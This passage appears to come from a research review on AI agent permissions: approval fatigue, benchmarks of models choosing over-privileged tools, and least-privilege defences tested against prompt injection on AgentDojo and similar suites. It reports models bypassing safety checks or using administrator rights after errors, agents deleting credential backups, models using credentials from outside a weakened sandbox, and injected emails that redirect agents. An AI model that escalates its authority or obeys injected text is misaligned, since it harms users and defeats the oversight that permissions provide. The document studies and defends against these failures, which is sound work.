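The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with code they depend on. The decline within sessions fits approval fatigue, but the testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest. Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its automated reviewer, and it does not report how often testers refused harmless commands. Willison agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but noted that the reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate for working developers, but it is still good evidence that many people will approve a command whose text is plainly dangerous.

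This failure differs from the one in the Vite case, where even careful reading of the command would not have revealed what was in the script. Here, a fuller record would not have helped testers who did not read the command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, so both failures can easily occur together.

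People refused much more often in an experiment with different prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group saw a plain-language description of every action and had to approve or refuse it. They approved the unrequested actions 40.3% of the time and the necessary ones 94.1% of the time. Approval of the unrequested actions ranged from 20.6% for posting publicly that the user was travelling to 88.2% for phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

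These participants clearly told requests apart. They also had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, whereas a developer may see dozens of harmless prompts in a row. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference from Anthropic's result the wording explains.

Results from a second group suggest that the number of prompts does not fully explain why participants approved unrequested actions. This group set rules in advance for four kinds of action and mostly chose to have the assistant ask. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet 60.4% of the unrequested actions went ahead, nearly all after a participant explicitly approved them.

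### Fatigue or justified trust

People may also approve more because experience has given them good reason to. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

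Yu and colleagues think habit explains why reviewers approved more and inspected less better than justified trust does, because trusting reviewers would approve more without inspecting less. That inference is weak, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would sensibly spend less time checking its work, and better code would also attract fewer comments. They had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it did. Reviewing finished code is also a different task from answering a permission prompt.

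*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes survey answers about permissions from 107 software practitioners, though people may not describe their own habits accurately. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That habit would not help with a command like Vite's installation if the prompt gave no sign that the command would write anything.

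Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Code review cannot make up for this, because a script that reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

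### Approvals that outlast the prompt

Tired users can also stop the prompts, which lets the agent run later commands without asking. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

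OpenAI found a similar pattern among its own staff who used its coding agent, Codex. A sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", a rule that also covers programs the agent has not yet written.

Some users who give up prompts may instead supervise by interrupting the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users grant more autonomy. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite usage data showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it comes too late for a command that deletes a file or sends a key within a second. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may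 only be tired of being asked.

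## Experiments on how much authority models choose to use

If users approve nearly every request, an agent's effective authority depends largely on what it tries to do. An agent often has several tools that could do the same job, and some can affect far more than others. Researchers have tested which tools models choose when a weaker one would be enough.

### ToolPrivBench

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three weaker tools and three stronger ones. In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The weaker tools use ordinary channels, such as the registrar's system. The stronger ones include a tool that forces the enrolment past all the usual checks and another that writes directly to the database.

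The stronger tools go beyond what the task needs in one of five ways:

- *Authority escalation* (139 scenarios): the tool uses administrator rights for a job that ordinary rights would cover.
- *Safety bypass* (116): it skips validation or approval.
- *Scope expansion* (99): it affects many users or systems instead of one.
- *Data over-exposure* (99): it reads or reveals more data than necessary.
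- *Temporal persistence* (91): it makes a lasting change where a temporary one would do.

The test is fair only if the weaker tools can do the job. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 judged from each tool's description whether it could complete the task alone, and the researchers kept a tool only if both models agreed that it could. Two people with experience in AI safety then reviewed every scenario, and a third helped settle disagreements. They discarded scenarios in which a weaker tool fell short or the difference in privilege was unclear. None of the tools was real, so all of these checks relied on descriptions.

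An agent had up to five turns. The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error that had nothing to do with access rights, and a second call to the same tool worked. The stronger tools worked immediately. If *U* is the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out and *p*(*t*) is the privilege of tool *t*, choosing a tool *h* is over-privileged when

*p*(*l*) < *p*(*h*) for some *l* in *U*.

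The researchers counted the scenarios in which an agent used a stronger tool before it had tried all three weaker ones. They also recorded how many weaker tools it had tried by then. A count of zero meant the agent had chosen a stronger tool immediately, and one or two meant it had escalated after an error without trying the remaining weaker tools.

| Model | Over-privileged use, all scenarios (%) | Authority escalation (%) | Safety bypass (%) | Scope expansion (%) |
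|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9 | 83.5 | 87.1 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 28.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 24.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7 | 14.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
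| GLM-5 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The overall figures for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM-5 are averages of their published rates for the five types, weighted by the number of scenarios.

Six of the eleven models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Most models were much more likely to use administrator rights or skip a check than to affect more users than necessary. Yang and colleagues suggest that models tend to choose tools that remove obstacles. But each type of excess privilege was tested with different invented tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording of the tool descriptions.

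Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. One such method, AgentAlign, cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Learning when to refuse does not teach a model which tool to use for a harmless request, such as enrolling a student.

### After a tool fails

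Most of the over-privileged choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 made 5 of its 53 over-privileged choices without first trying a weaker tool, 13 after trying one and 35 after trying two.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models with and without errors to measure the effect of failure. Without errors, Qwen3-8B used a stronger tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With errors, they escalated early in 56.6% and 63.4%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% in both cases.

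The errors in the benchmark described temporary faults, and repeating the call would have worked. In other cases, an error can be a good reason to try something else, as when a clerk whose enrolment form is down asks an administrator for help.

The benchmark's main measure also excludes any use of a stronger tool after the agent has tried all three weaker tools once, even though each weaker tool would have worked on a second call. When Parkinson and colleagues reran the benchmark, Kimi K2.5 used a stronger tool before that point in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

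### Showing models how powerful each tool is

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether models would choose differently if they could see each tool's privilege. They labelled every tool description with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. For example, a tool that changed an employee's manager through the normal personnel system was labelled "write, cost 3/10", and one that edited the employee database directly was labelled "administer, cost 8/10".

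Claude Sonnet 5.5 drafted labels for all 3,264 tools without seeing which ones the benchmark classed as stronger. An independent rater labelled 150 of the tools and agreed with the final class for 82% of them.

The researchers ran eight models on all 544 scenarios under five conditions:

- no added information;
- an instruction to use the tool with the fewest necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry it or try others at the same level;
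- the privilege labels;
- both the labels and the instruction;
- neutral labels in the same format, which gave each tool's typical response time.

Privilege labels significantly reduced early escalation in seven of the eight models, with the largest fall, 19.3 percentage points, in Qwen3.5-397B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 1.5% and barely changed. Neutral labels did not significantly reduce early escalation in any model and significantly increased it in two, so the benefit of privilege labels came from the information about privilege, not the extra text.

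The table also shows *safe completion*, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without using a stronger tool at any point.

| Model | Early escalation, no added information (%) | Early escalation, labels (%) | Safe completion, no added information (%) | Safe completion, labels (%) | Safe completion, instruction (%) | Safe completion, both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
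| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 11.8 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 69.1 | 41.4 | 63.4 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 18.8 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 19.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 39.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 68.9 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

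Labels alone changed safe completion by less than three points for six of the models. Most of these models still used a stronger tool about as often, but later. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B was asked to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one weaker tool, got an error and switched to a stronger one. With labels, it tried each of the three weaker tools once, got an error each time and then used the same stronger tool. With the labels and the instruction, it retried its first call, and the retry worked.

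The labels showed which tools were stronger, but only the instruction suggested repeating a failed call. With both, Qwen3.5-397B safely completed 51.1% of scenarios, up from 18.8% at the start, the largest gain of any model. The experiment did not test the instruction's advice to retry separately from its mention of privilege. Since every weaker tool worked the second time, the advice to retry might have produced much of the gain without the mention of privilege.

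A low escalation rate can also mean that the agent did not finish the job. Without added information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios by any means. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Some users would prefer that to an administrator override. Llama's lower escalation rate with labels is less encouraging, because its overall completion fell from 82.0% to 45.2% and it often called tools that did not exist.

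The rates also depend on how researchers run the test. Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The five larger models ranked in the same order in both studies, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing them than for estimating how often each would misuse a tool at work.

When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers on a subset of 100 scenarios, two of the small models kept most of the benefit. Labels can therefore help even if they contain accidental errors, but a model may also follow a false label. As with MCP's "read-only" hints, someone has to make sure an attacker cannot write the labels.

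Real permissions can also be hard to rank on one scale. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its cloud services, have no single least-privileged grant, compared with only 3.2% for Google's services. In these cases, the alternatives allow different operations, and none is weaker than all the others. Microsoft's own scale puts a grant that reaches 355 endpoints, or types of request, at the same level as one that reaches 11. ToolPrivBench avoids this difficulty because its reviewers removed unclear cases.

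### Stating the permissions a task needs

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks, to test whether models can work out from scratch what permissions a task requires. This is harder than choosing among six tools. The model reads the task, examines the environment and writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and programs check whether the policy lets the work succeed and whether it lets an attack succeed.

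Leading models often left out permissions that the work required and granted unnecessary ones, including access to sensitive files. Making a model more cautious would therefore fix the unnecessary grants but make it leave out more of the required permissions. Choosing permissions is hard partly because some needs appear only when a program runs, such as tcpdump's need to look up domain names.

More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, granting either too much authority or too little. It worked better to have the model first simulate the task step by step and list everything it might need, then review the list and remove any entry it could not justify. This two-stage method raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and it made attacks less successful against every model.

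### What managers grant to subagents

A model that delegates work also has to decide how much authority to give each subagent. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as managers in 41 simulated workplace scenarios. The manager could read only text and could directly access only some of the files, so it had to create subagents to finish the work. It chose each subagent's tools and permitted file paths. All managers used the same pool of subagent models, which made differences between managers easier to see.

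The main measure of restraint was *workspace-permission precision*, the number of files a subagent opened divided by the number it was allowed to open. Among the managers, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 49.2% and GLM-4.7-Flash lowest at 11.7%. Managers did better with tools. Except under GLM-4.7-Flash, subagents used about 67% to 80% of the tools they were given, and those meant only to read rarely received a tool that changes files.

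Xiong and colleagues report that broader grants did not improve the results, because the subagents never used the extra files and tools. A weakness of the measure is that it counts the files a subagent opened, which may differ from those it needed. A manager would score perfectly if its subagent read every file it could reach, but poorly if the subagent opened only the right document in a folder of twenty.

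Precision also doesn't measure whether grants are too narrow. DeepSeek-v4-Pro had one of the higher precision scores, 46.3%, but its subagents tried to reach forbidden paths an average of 5.78 times each, compared with 0.48 for GPT-5.5's. Some of those attempts may have been for files the subagents needed but had not been given access to.

### Training models to use less

Yang and colleagues trained small models to prefer weaker tools. After showing a model worked examples, they let it practise and rewarded the results. Finishing with weaker tools alone earned 1 point, using a stronger tool after trying every weaker one earned 0.3, and using a stronger tool earlier lost 1. Over-privileged use by Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no change in its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic. However, the weaker tools in the practice tasks failed once and then worked, as they did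 in the test, so the model may have partly learned that a second call succeeds.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks with working tools. A program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. For a whole run, *z*, it kept the highest score on each dimension and compared it with the level that the task required, *r*:

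excess = max(*z* − *r*, 0), calculated separately for each dimension.

Editing a file carries no penalty when the task requires it, but reading a password along the way carries one. The program scored each action before it ran and again from its observed effects. It also counted actions that the model attempted but the environment blocked.

On 500 new tasks, the trained model completed the task without using excess authority in 98.5% of trials, compared with 64.4% before training. The share of trials with excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%.

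The habit transferred poorly to other tests. On ToolPrivBench, over-privileged use was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. On *FORTIS* (2026), in which models choose skills (packaged instructions for a kind of job) and then tools, over-privileged use fell only from 43.3% to 40.7%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. Over-privileged use on that benchmark fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the model was also instructed to use the least privilege. This improvement came from practising the same kind of problem, although the extra tasks did not copy the benchmark's scenarios.

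Good grants for managers to learn from are hard to find, because a record of a successful task shows which files a subagent opened but not which it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) builds training examples from skills, which often describe the tools and files that each step requires. Training on these examples raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's workspace precision on ClawArena-Team from 35.4% to 59.5% and its task success from 45.0% to 56.6%. Training the same model on general examples of agents working together lowered its precision to 22.4%.

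### A model's habits and its authority

All six tools stayed available in every ToolPrivBench condition. Adding labels and the instruction reduced the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B used a stronger tool from 77.2% to 39.3%. This did not reduce the model's authority, because it could still have used a stronger tool in every scenario.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a GitHub example of how far an agent's permissions can exceed what its task requires. A user asks an agent to summarize the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the agent holds a common kind of broad access token, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A well-trained model might use only the two tools it needs, but the token would still allow everything else if injected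 text led the model to try it.

Agents with the same permissions can also behave very differently. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes four coding agents that received the same request to tidy a folder of five files, only two of which were rubbish. Each agent kept a different set, and three of the four deleted a backup of login credentials. The permission to delete rubbish also covered the backup, so the agents did not need a more powerful tool to delete it.

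A habit of using no more authority than a task needs makes accidents less likely, and it may help against attacks. Tu and Tu planted secrets in their tests as bait. On 200 tasks of kinds not seen in training, the untrained model tried to access the secrets 79 times and the trained model never did. But the ToolPrivBench experiments involved no attacker, so a low rate there may not hold when a model reads hostile text.

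Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. A gap in a sandbox gives a model the same authority whether or not the model uses it.

How much authority a model tends to grant is different from how much it tends to use. If a manager gives a subagent access to fewer files and the software enforces the limit, the subagent has less authority, but the manager's own authority does not change. Likewise, a tighter policy in AuthBench would restrict the agent that runs under it.

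The weaker tools were sufficient in every ToolPrivBench scenario, so an operator could have removed the stronger ones without making any task impossible. Some systems remove such tools automatically. The operator of a real agent rarely knows in advance which tools will be enough, and the AuthBench results suggest that asking the model is not yet a reliable way to find out.

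## Experiments with narrower and shorter-lived grants

Software can set new limits for each task and enforce them outside the model, even if nobody can list in advance every tool an agent will need. Researchers have built several systems that do this. They differ mainly in who writes the limits and how much of each call the software checks.

### AgentDojo

Most of these systems' developers tested them on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. The agent gets one of 97 ordinary jobs, such as paying a bill described in a file. In a security test, something the agent reads while doing the job also contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to another account. Within each setting, the benchmark pairs every job with every attacker's goal. The bank has 16 jobs and 9 goals,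 so it accounts for 144 of the 629 security tests. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark now has more than 900 such pairs.

It has three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of jobs the agent completes when there is no attack.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's job without harmful side effects.
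- *Attack success rate* is the share of security tests in which the attacker's goal is met.

Ordinary code checks the final state of the simulation, for example whether money has moved. A language model acting as judge might be misled by the same injected text as the agent.

The attack success rate counts effects, so it measures the authority that an attacker exercised. It covers only the attacks that researchers tried, so it is not an upper bound on the authority an attacker could exercise. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack but fails against one designed to get round it.

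The tests also favour defences that remove tools. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) counted 524 tests in which the attacker needed a different tool from the one the user's job required, and 85 in which the attacker misused the same tool. One simple defence has a model pick the tools a job needs and hides the rest. In the paper's tests with Qwen3-max, it cut attack success from 21.2% to 1.5%, but benign utility also fell, from 66.3% to 48.3%.

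### Progent: rules written for each task

A rule about a tool's arguments can be narrower than a rule about the whole tool. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes such rules from the user's request. An ordinary program then checks each call's tool name and argument values, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

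1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack. The model proposes new rules that also allow reading mail, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack.
3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, and the model narrows the Slack rule to messages to `alice`.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending mail, so the program blocks the call.

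In steps 2 and 4, an email leads the agent to want a new tool, and only one of the requests is legitimate. Progent does not try to tell them apart automatically. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*).

A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks this condition. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

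With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report little change in task success on either benchmark.

Every expansion was approved automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user. The guarantee about expansions therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0% attack success rate, which shows how well the model wrote the rules. Attack success was 2.5% when the first rules stayed fixed throughout the task, and zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly few to consider.

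### MiniScope: the smallest set of existing permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the choice of permissions to a solver. They start from the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already offer to outside applications, each of which covers a set of operations. The agent submits a plan listing the operations it wants to perform, and the solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

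minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, with every planned operation covered by at least one chosen scope.

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 otherwise, and cost(*v*) is the number of operations that *v* allows. A solver is useful because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one route in the scope hierarchy.

The user then refuses the new scopes or allows them once, for the session, or permanently. A separate program holds the user's credentials and attaches them to a call only if the granted scopes cover it. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent's new plan needs a broader Gmail scope, so the user sees a request for full access and can refuse.

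Zhu and colleagues measured how often language models chose as small a set of scopes as the solver did, not how often attacks succeeded. Commercial models did so in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. The solver also identified six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when scopes covering 32 would have been enough, and the extra access included changing and deleting mail.

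Users must confirm legitimate calls that fall outside the granted scopes, so narrow limits take up their attention. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation, depending on the simulated user's habits. The system increased task time by 1% to 6%.

MiniScope does not check arguments, so once a user grants a scope for sending mail, the agent can write to anyone. Its default cost formula counts operations, not the harm they could do, so a scope that allows one deletion gets a lower cost than one that allows two kinds of reading. Developers can substitute another formula. That choice matters most when two sufficient grants allow different things and neither is smaller, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope leaves such cases to the formula.

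### ToolFence: limits set before the agent reads anything

In ToolFence, a separate model reads the user's request and a vetted list of tools before the agent has seen any untrusted text. It lists the permitted calls and specifies where each argument may come from. A sensitive value must appear in the user's request or a trusted record, or come from a named field in the output of a named tool. The agent may choose other values freely. Each permission also belongs to a stage of the task and normally has a limited number of uses.

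Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill. A program with no language model checks each proposed payment. It refuses a payment to an account named in some other message, because the account must come from the bill. It also refuses a second identical payment, because the agent has already used its permission to pay once.

If the list omits a step that the task needs, a second isolated model reviews the agent's proposal and can add a permission. Li and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. These are the results with Qwen3-max:

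| Benchmark | Where the attacker's text appears | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success, ToolFence (%) | Benign utility, no defence (%) | Benign utility, ToolFence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Emails, files and web pages | 21.2 | 0.0 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| ASB | Tool results and stored memory | 40.2 | 4.2 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1 | 6.1 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
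| AgentLAB | Several records read during a long task | 76.3 | 29.4 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

On AgentDojo, utility under attack rose from 55.2% to 62.1%, because fewer attacks diverted the agent from its job. Much of the protection came from the checks on arguments. When the researchers removed them in a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

The researchers also measured false refusals directly. In a collection of recorded and constructed proposals, ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate calls and five of the 285 unauthorized ones. The limits on stages and uses each stopped 113 unauthorized calls, but the researchers had added proposals designed to break those two limits. The results therefore show that the limits work as designed, but not how many real attacks would violate them.

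### AgentCap: a signed right for each call

*AgentCap* issues a signed token for each approved call. The token specifies the agent, action, resource and session, as well as its expiry time and the number of uses allowed. In the sample policy for a bank, the right to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment, and the recipient must appear in trusted information. People write the policy for each application.

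On 949 AgentDojo tests, AgentCap reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Benign utility fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only needed the agent to write a particular reply, which no check on tools can prevent. In others, the program enforced the policy correctly, but the policy's author had not restricted the argument that the attacker changed, or had not marked the source of its value as untrusted.

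### How long a grant lasts

A grant can be exactly right for one step and excessive at the next. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by counting, at every step, the rights an agent can use but does not need at that moment:

excess = Σ |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|, summed over the steps *t*.

*A*ₜ is the set of rights the agent can use at step *t*, and *P*ₜ is the set the step requires. In the paper's three-step example, an agent reads an object (R), changes a configuration (C) and sends a message (M).

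| Step | Right needed | Excess if it holds all three throughout | Excess if rights accumulate | Excess if each right ends with its step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | R | 2 (C, M) | 0 | 0 |
| Configure | C | 2 (R, M) | 1 (R) | 0 |
| Send | M | 2 (R, C) | 2 (R, C) | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 3 | 0 |

When rights accumulate, all three units of excess are *stale*, meaning that the agent has finished with the right but can still use it. An agent that holds every right throughout has the same three stale units, plus three from rights it received too early. Reducing stale excess therefore requires revoking rights, since granting them later removes only the excess from early grants.

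Yu and colleagues then ran 12 simulated workflows under four regimes. Average excess was 117.33 when the agent held every right in its area of work, 26 when it held all the rights its task would need, 13 when rights accumulated, and 0 when each right expired at the end of its step. Stale rights accounted for 13 of the excess in each of the first three regimes.

These figures follow from the design of the workflows. Every step needs exactly one new right, so a workflow of *n* steps has an excess of *n*(*n* − 1) if the agent holds all its rights throughout, and half that if it gains each right when it needs it and then keeps it. An equal mix of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps gives averages of exactly 26 and 13. The 117.33 depends mostly on how many unneeded rights the researchers included in each area. The best regime, Step Lease, scored zero because it took the right for each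 step from the same answer key that the researchers used for scoring. A real system would have to work out which right each step needs.

The small live test consisted of 24 runs in which a model called Qwen2 7B had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the runs, a delivery receipt then included an instruction to send a second message to an outsider, and the model tried to do so in all 12. The second message went out in all nine of these runs under the first three regimes and in none of the three under Step Lease. The model completed the user's task in every run. The three repetitions under each regime produced identical sequences of actions, so the test amounts to one demonstration for each regime.

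An MCP client that adds scopes during a task creates the accumulating regime, as does a MiniScope user who allows each scope for the session. AgentCap's 30-second tokens and ToolFence's single-use grants are closer to Step Lease, except that a policy author or a model decides the permission requests. Even during a short grant, injected text can redirect a legitimate message unless something also checks the recipient.

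An agent also retains what it learned through an access right after that right ends. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose that a session keep a permanent record of the kinds of access it has had. An agent that has read private data would be treated as having read it until the system discards its working context.

### Passing rights to subagents

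Limiting an agent achieves little if it can create a subagent without the same limits, because the subagent can then act for it, as Alice did for Bob. Rights should therefore stay the same or shrink each time an agent passes them on. In AgentCap, a child's token is valid only if

*a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e* and *d*′ < *d*.

A child token has the same action *a* and resource *r* as its parent, at most as many uses *b*, no later expiry *e*, and fewer further delegations *d*. Because this rule applies at every link, no agent lower in the chain can have a stronger token than the first. In tests, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to strengthen a delegated right or use it in an unrelated session.

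The rule has two gaps as written. It applies to each child separately, so a parent with ten uses could give ten to each of two children unless the system also kept a shared count of uses across agents, as ToolFence does. A parent also cannot narrow a right over a folder to a right over one file, because the rule requires the resource to stay the same.

Weak tokens limit a subagent's permission more reliably than its authority. A subagent that can only read files still returns text to its parent, and the parent may act on that text with broader rights. Progent can reduce this risk by applying one set of rules to a whole team. In a test with a coordinator and six specialists, it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. However, because all the agents share the same rules, no specialist has fewer rights than the team as a whole.

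Someone must also decide what each subagent needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* trained models to make this decision using examples built from skill files. A model turned each skill into a task with a step-by-step procedure that listed the tools and files for each step. A second process then discarded examples with errors, leaving 2,871 of 4,413. The training examples left out the procedures, so the trained models had to infer the grants from the task.

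Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B this way improved workspace precision and task success, as described earlier, and raised tool precision, the share of granted tools that subagents used, from 59.9% to 73.3%. Without the discarding, workspace precision was 30.5%, below the untrained model's 35.4%. Removing the grants from the examples while keeping everything else lowered workspace precision to 27.0% and also reduced task success.

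In one case, the model had to check a reported change to a land boundary. The untrained model gave its image analyst a whole folder and three tools for reading and searching. The trained model gave the analyst two satellite images, one metadata file and one reading tool. It similarly narrowed the grants to the survey and legal analysts, and completed all five rounds of the task, while the untrained model completed four. Narrower grants did not prevent the work in this case, and the rise in overall task success suggests that they rarely did. But a language model labeled what each step needed by reading the skill, so some labels may be wrong.

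### When the policy is wrong

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, because a checker can perfectly enforce a bad policy. It adds that hostile text in a tool's result might lead the model to relax the rules during a task.

Progent addresses the second point well. Even if hostile text fools the model, the solver identifies the relaxed rules as an expansion, and they do not take effect without approval. Operators can also write fixed rules that the model cannot override. The approval step protects users only if they refuse bad expansions, and the solver cannot detect errors in the initial rules.

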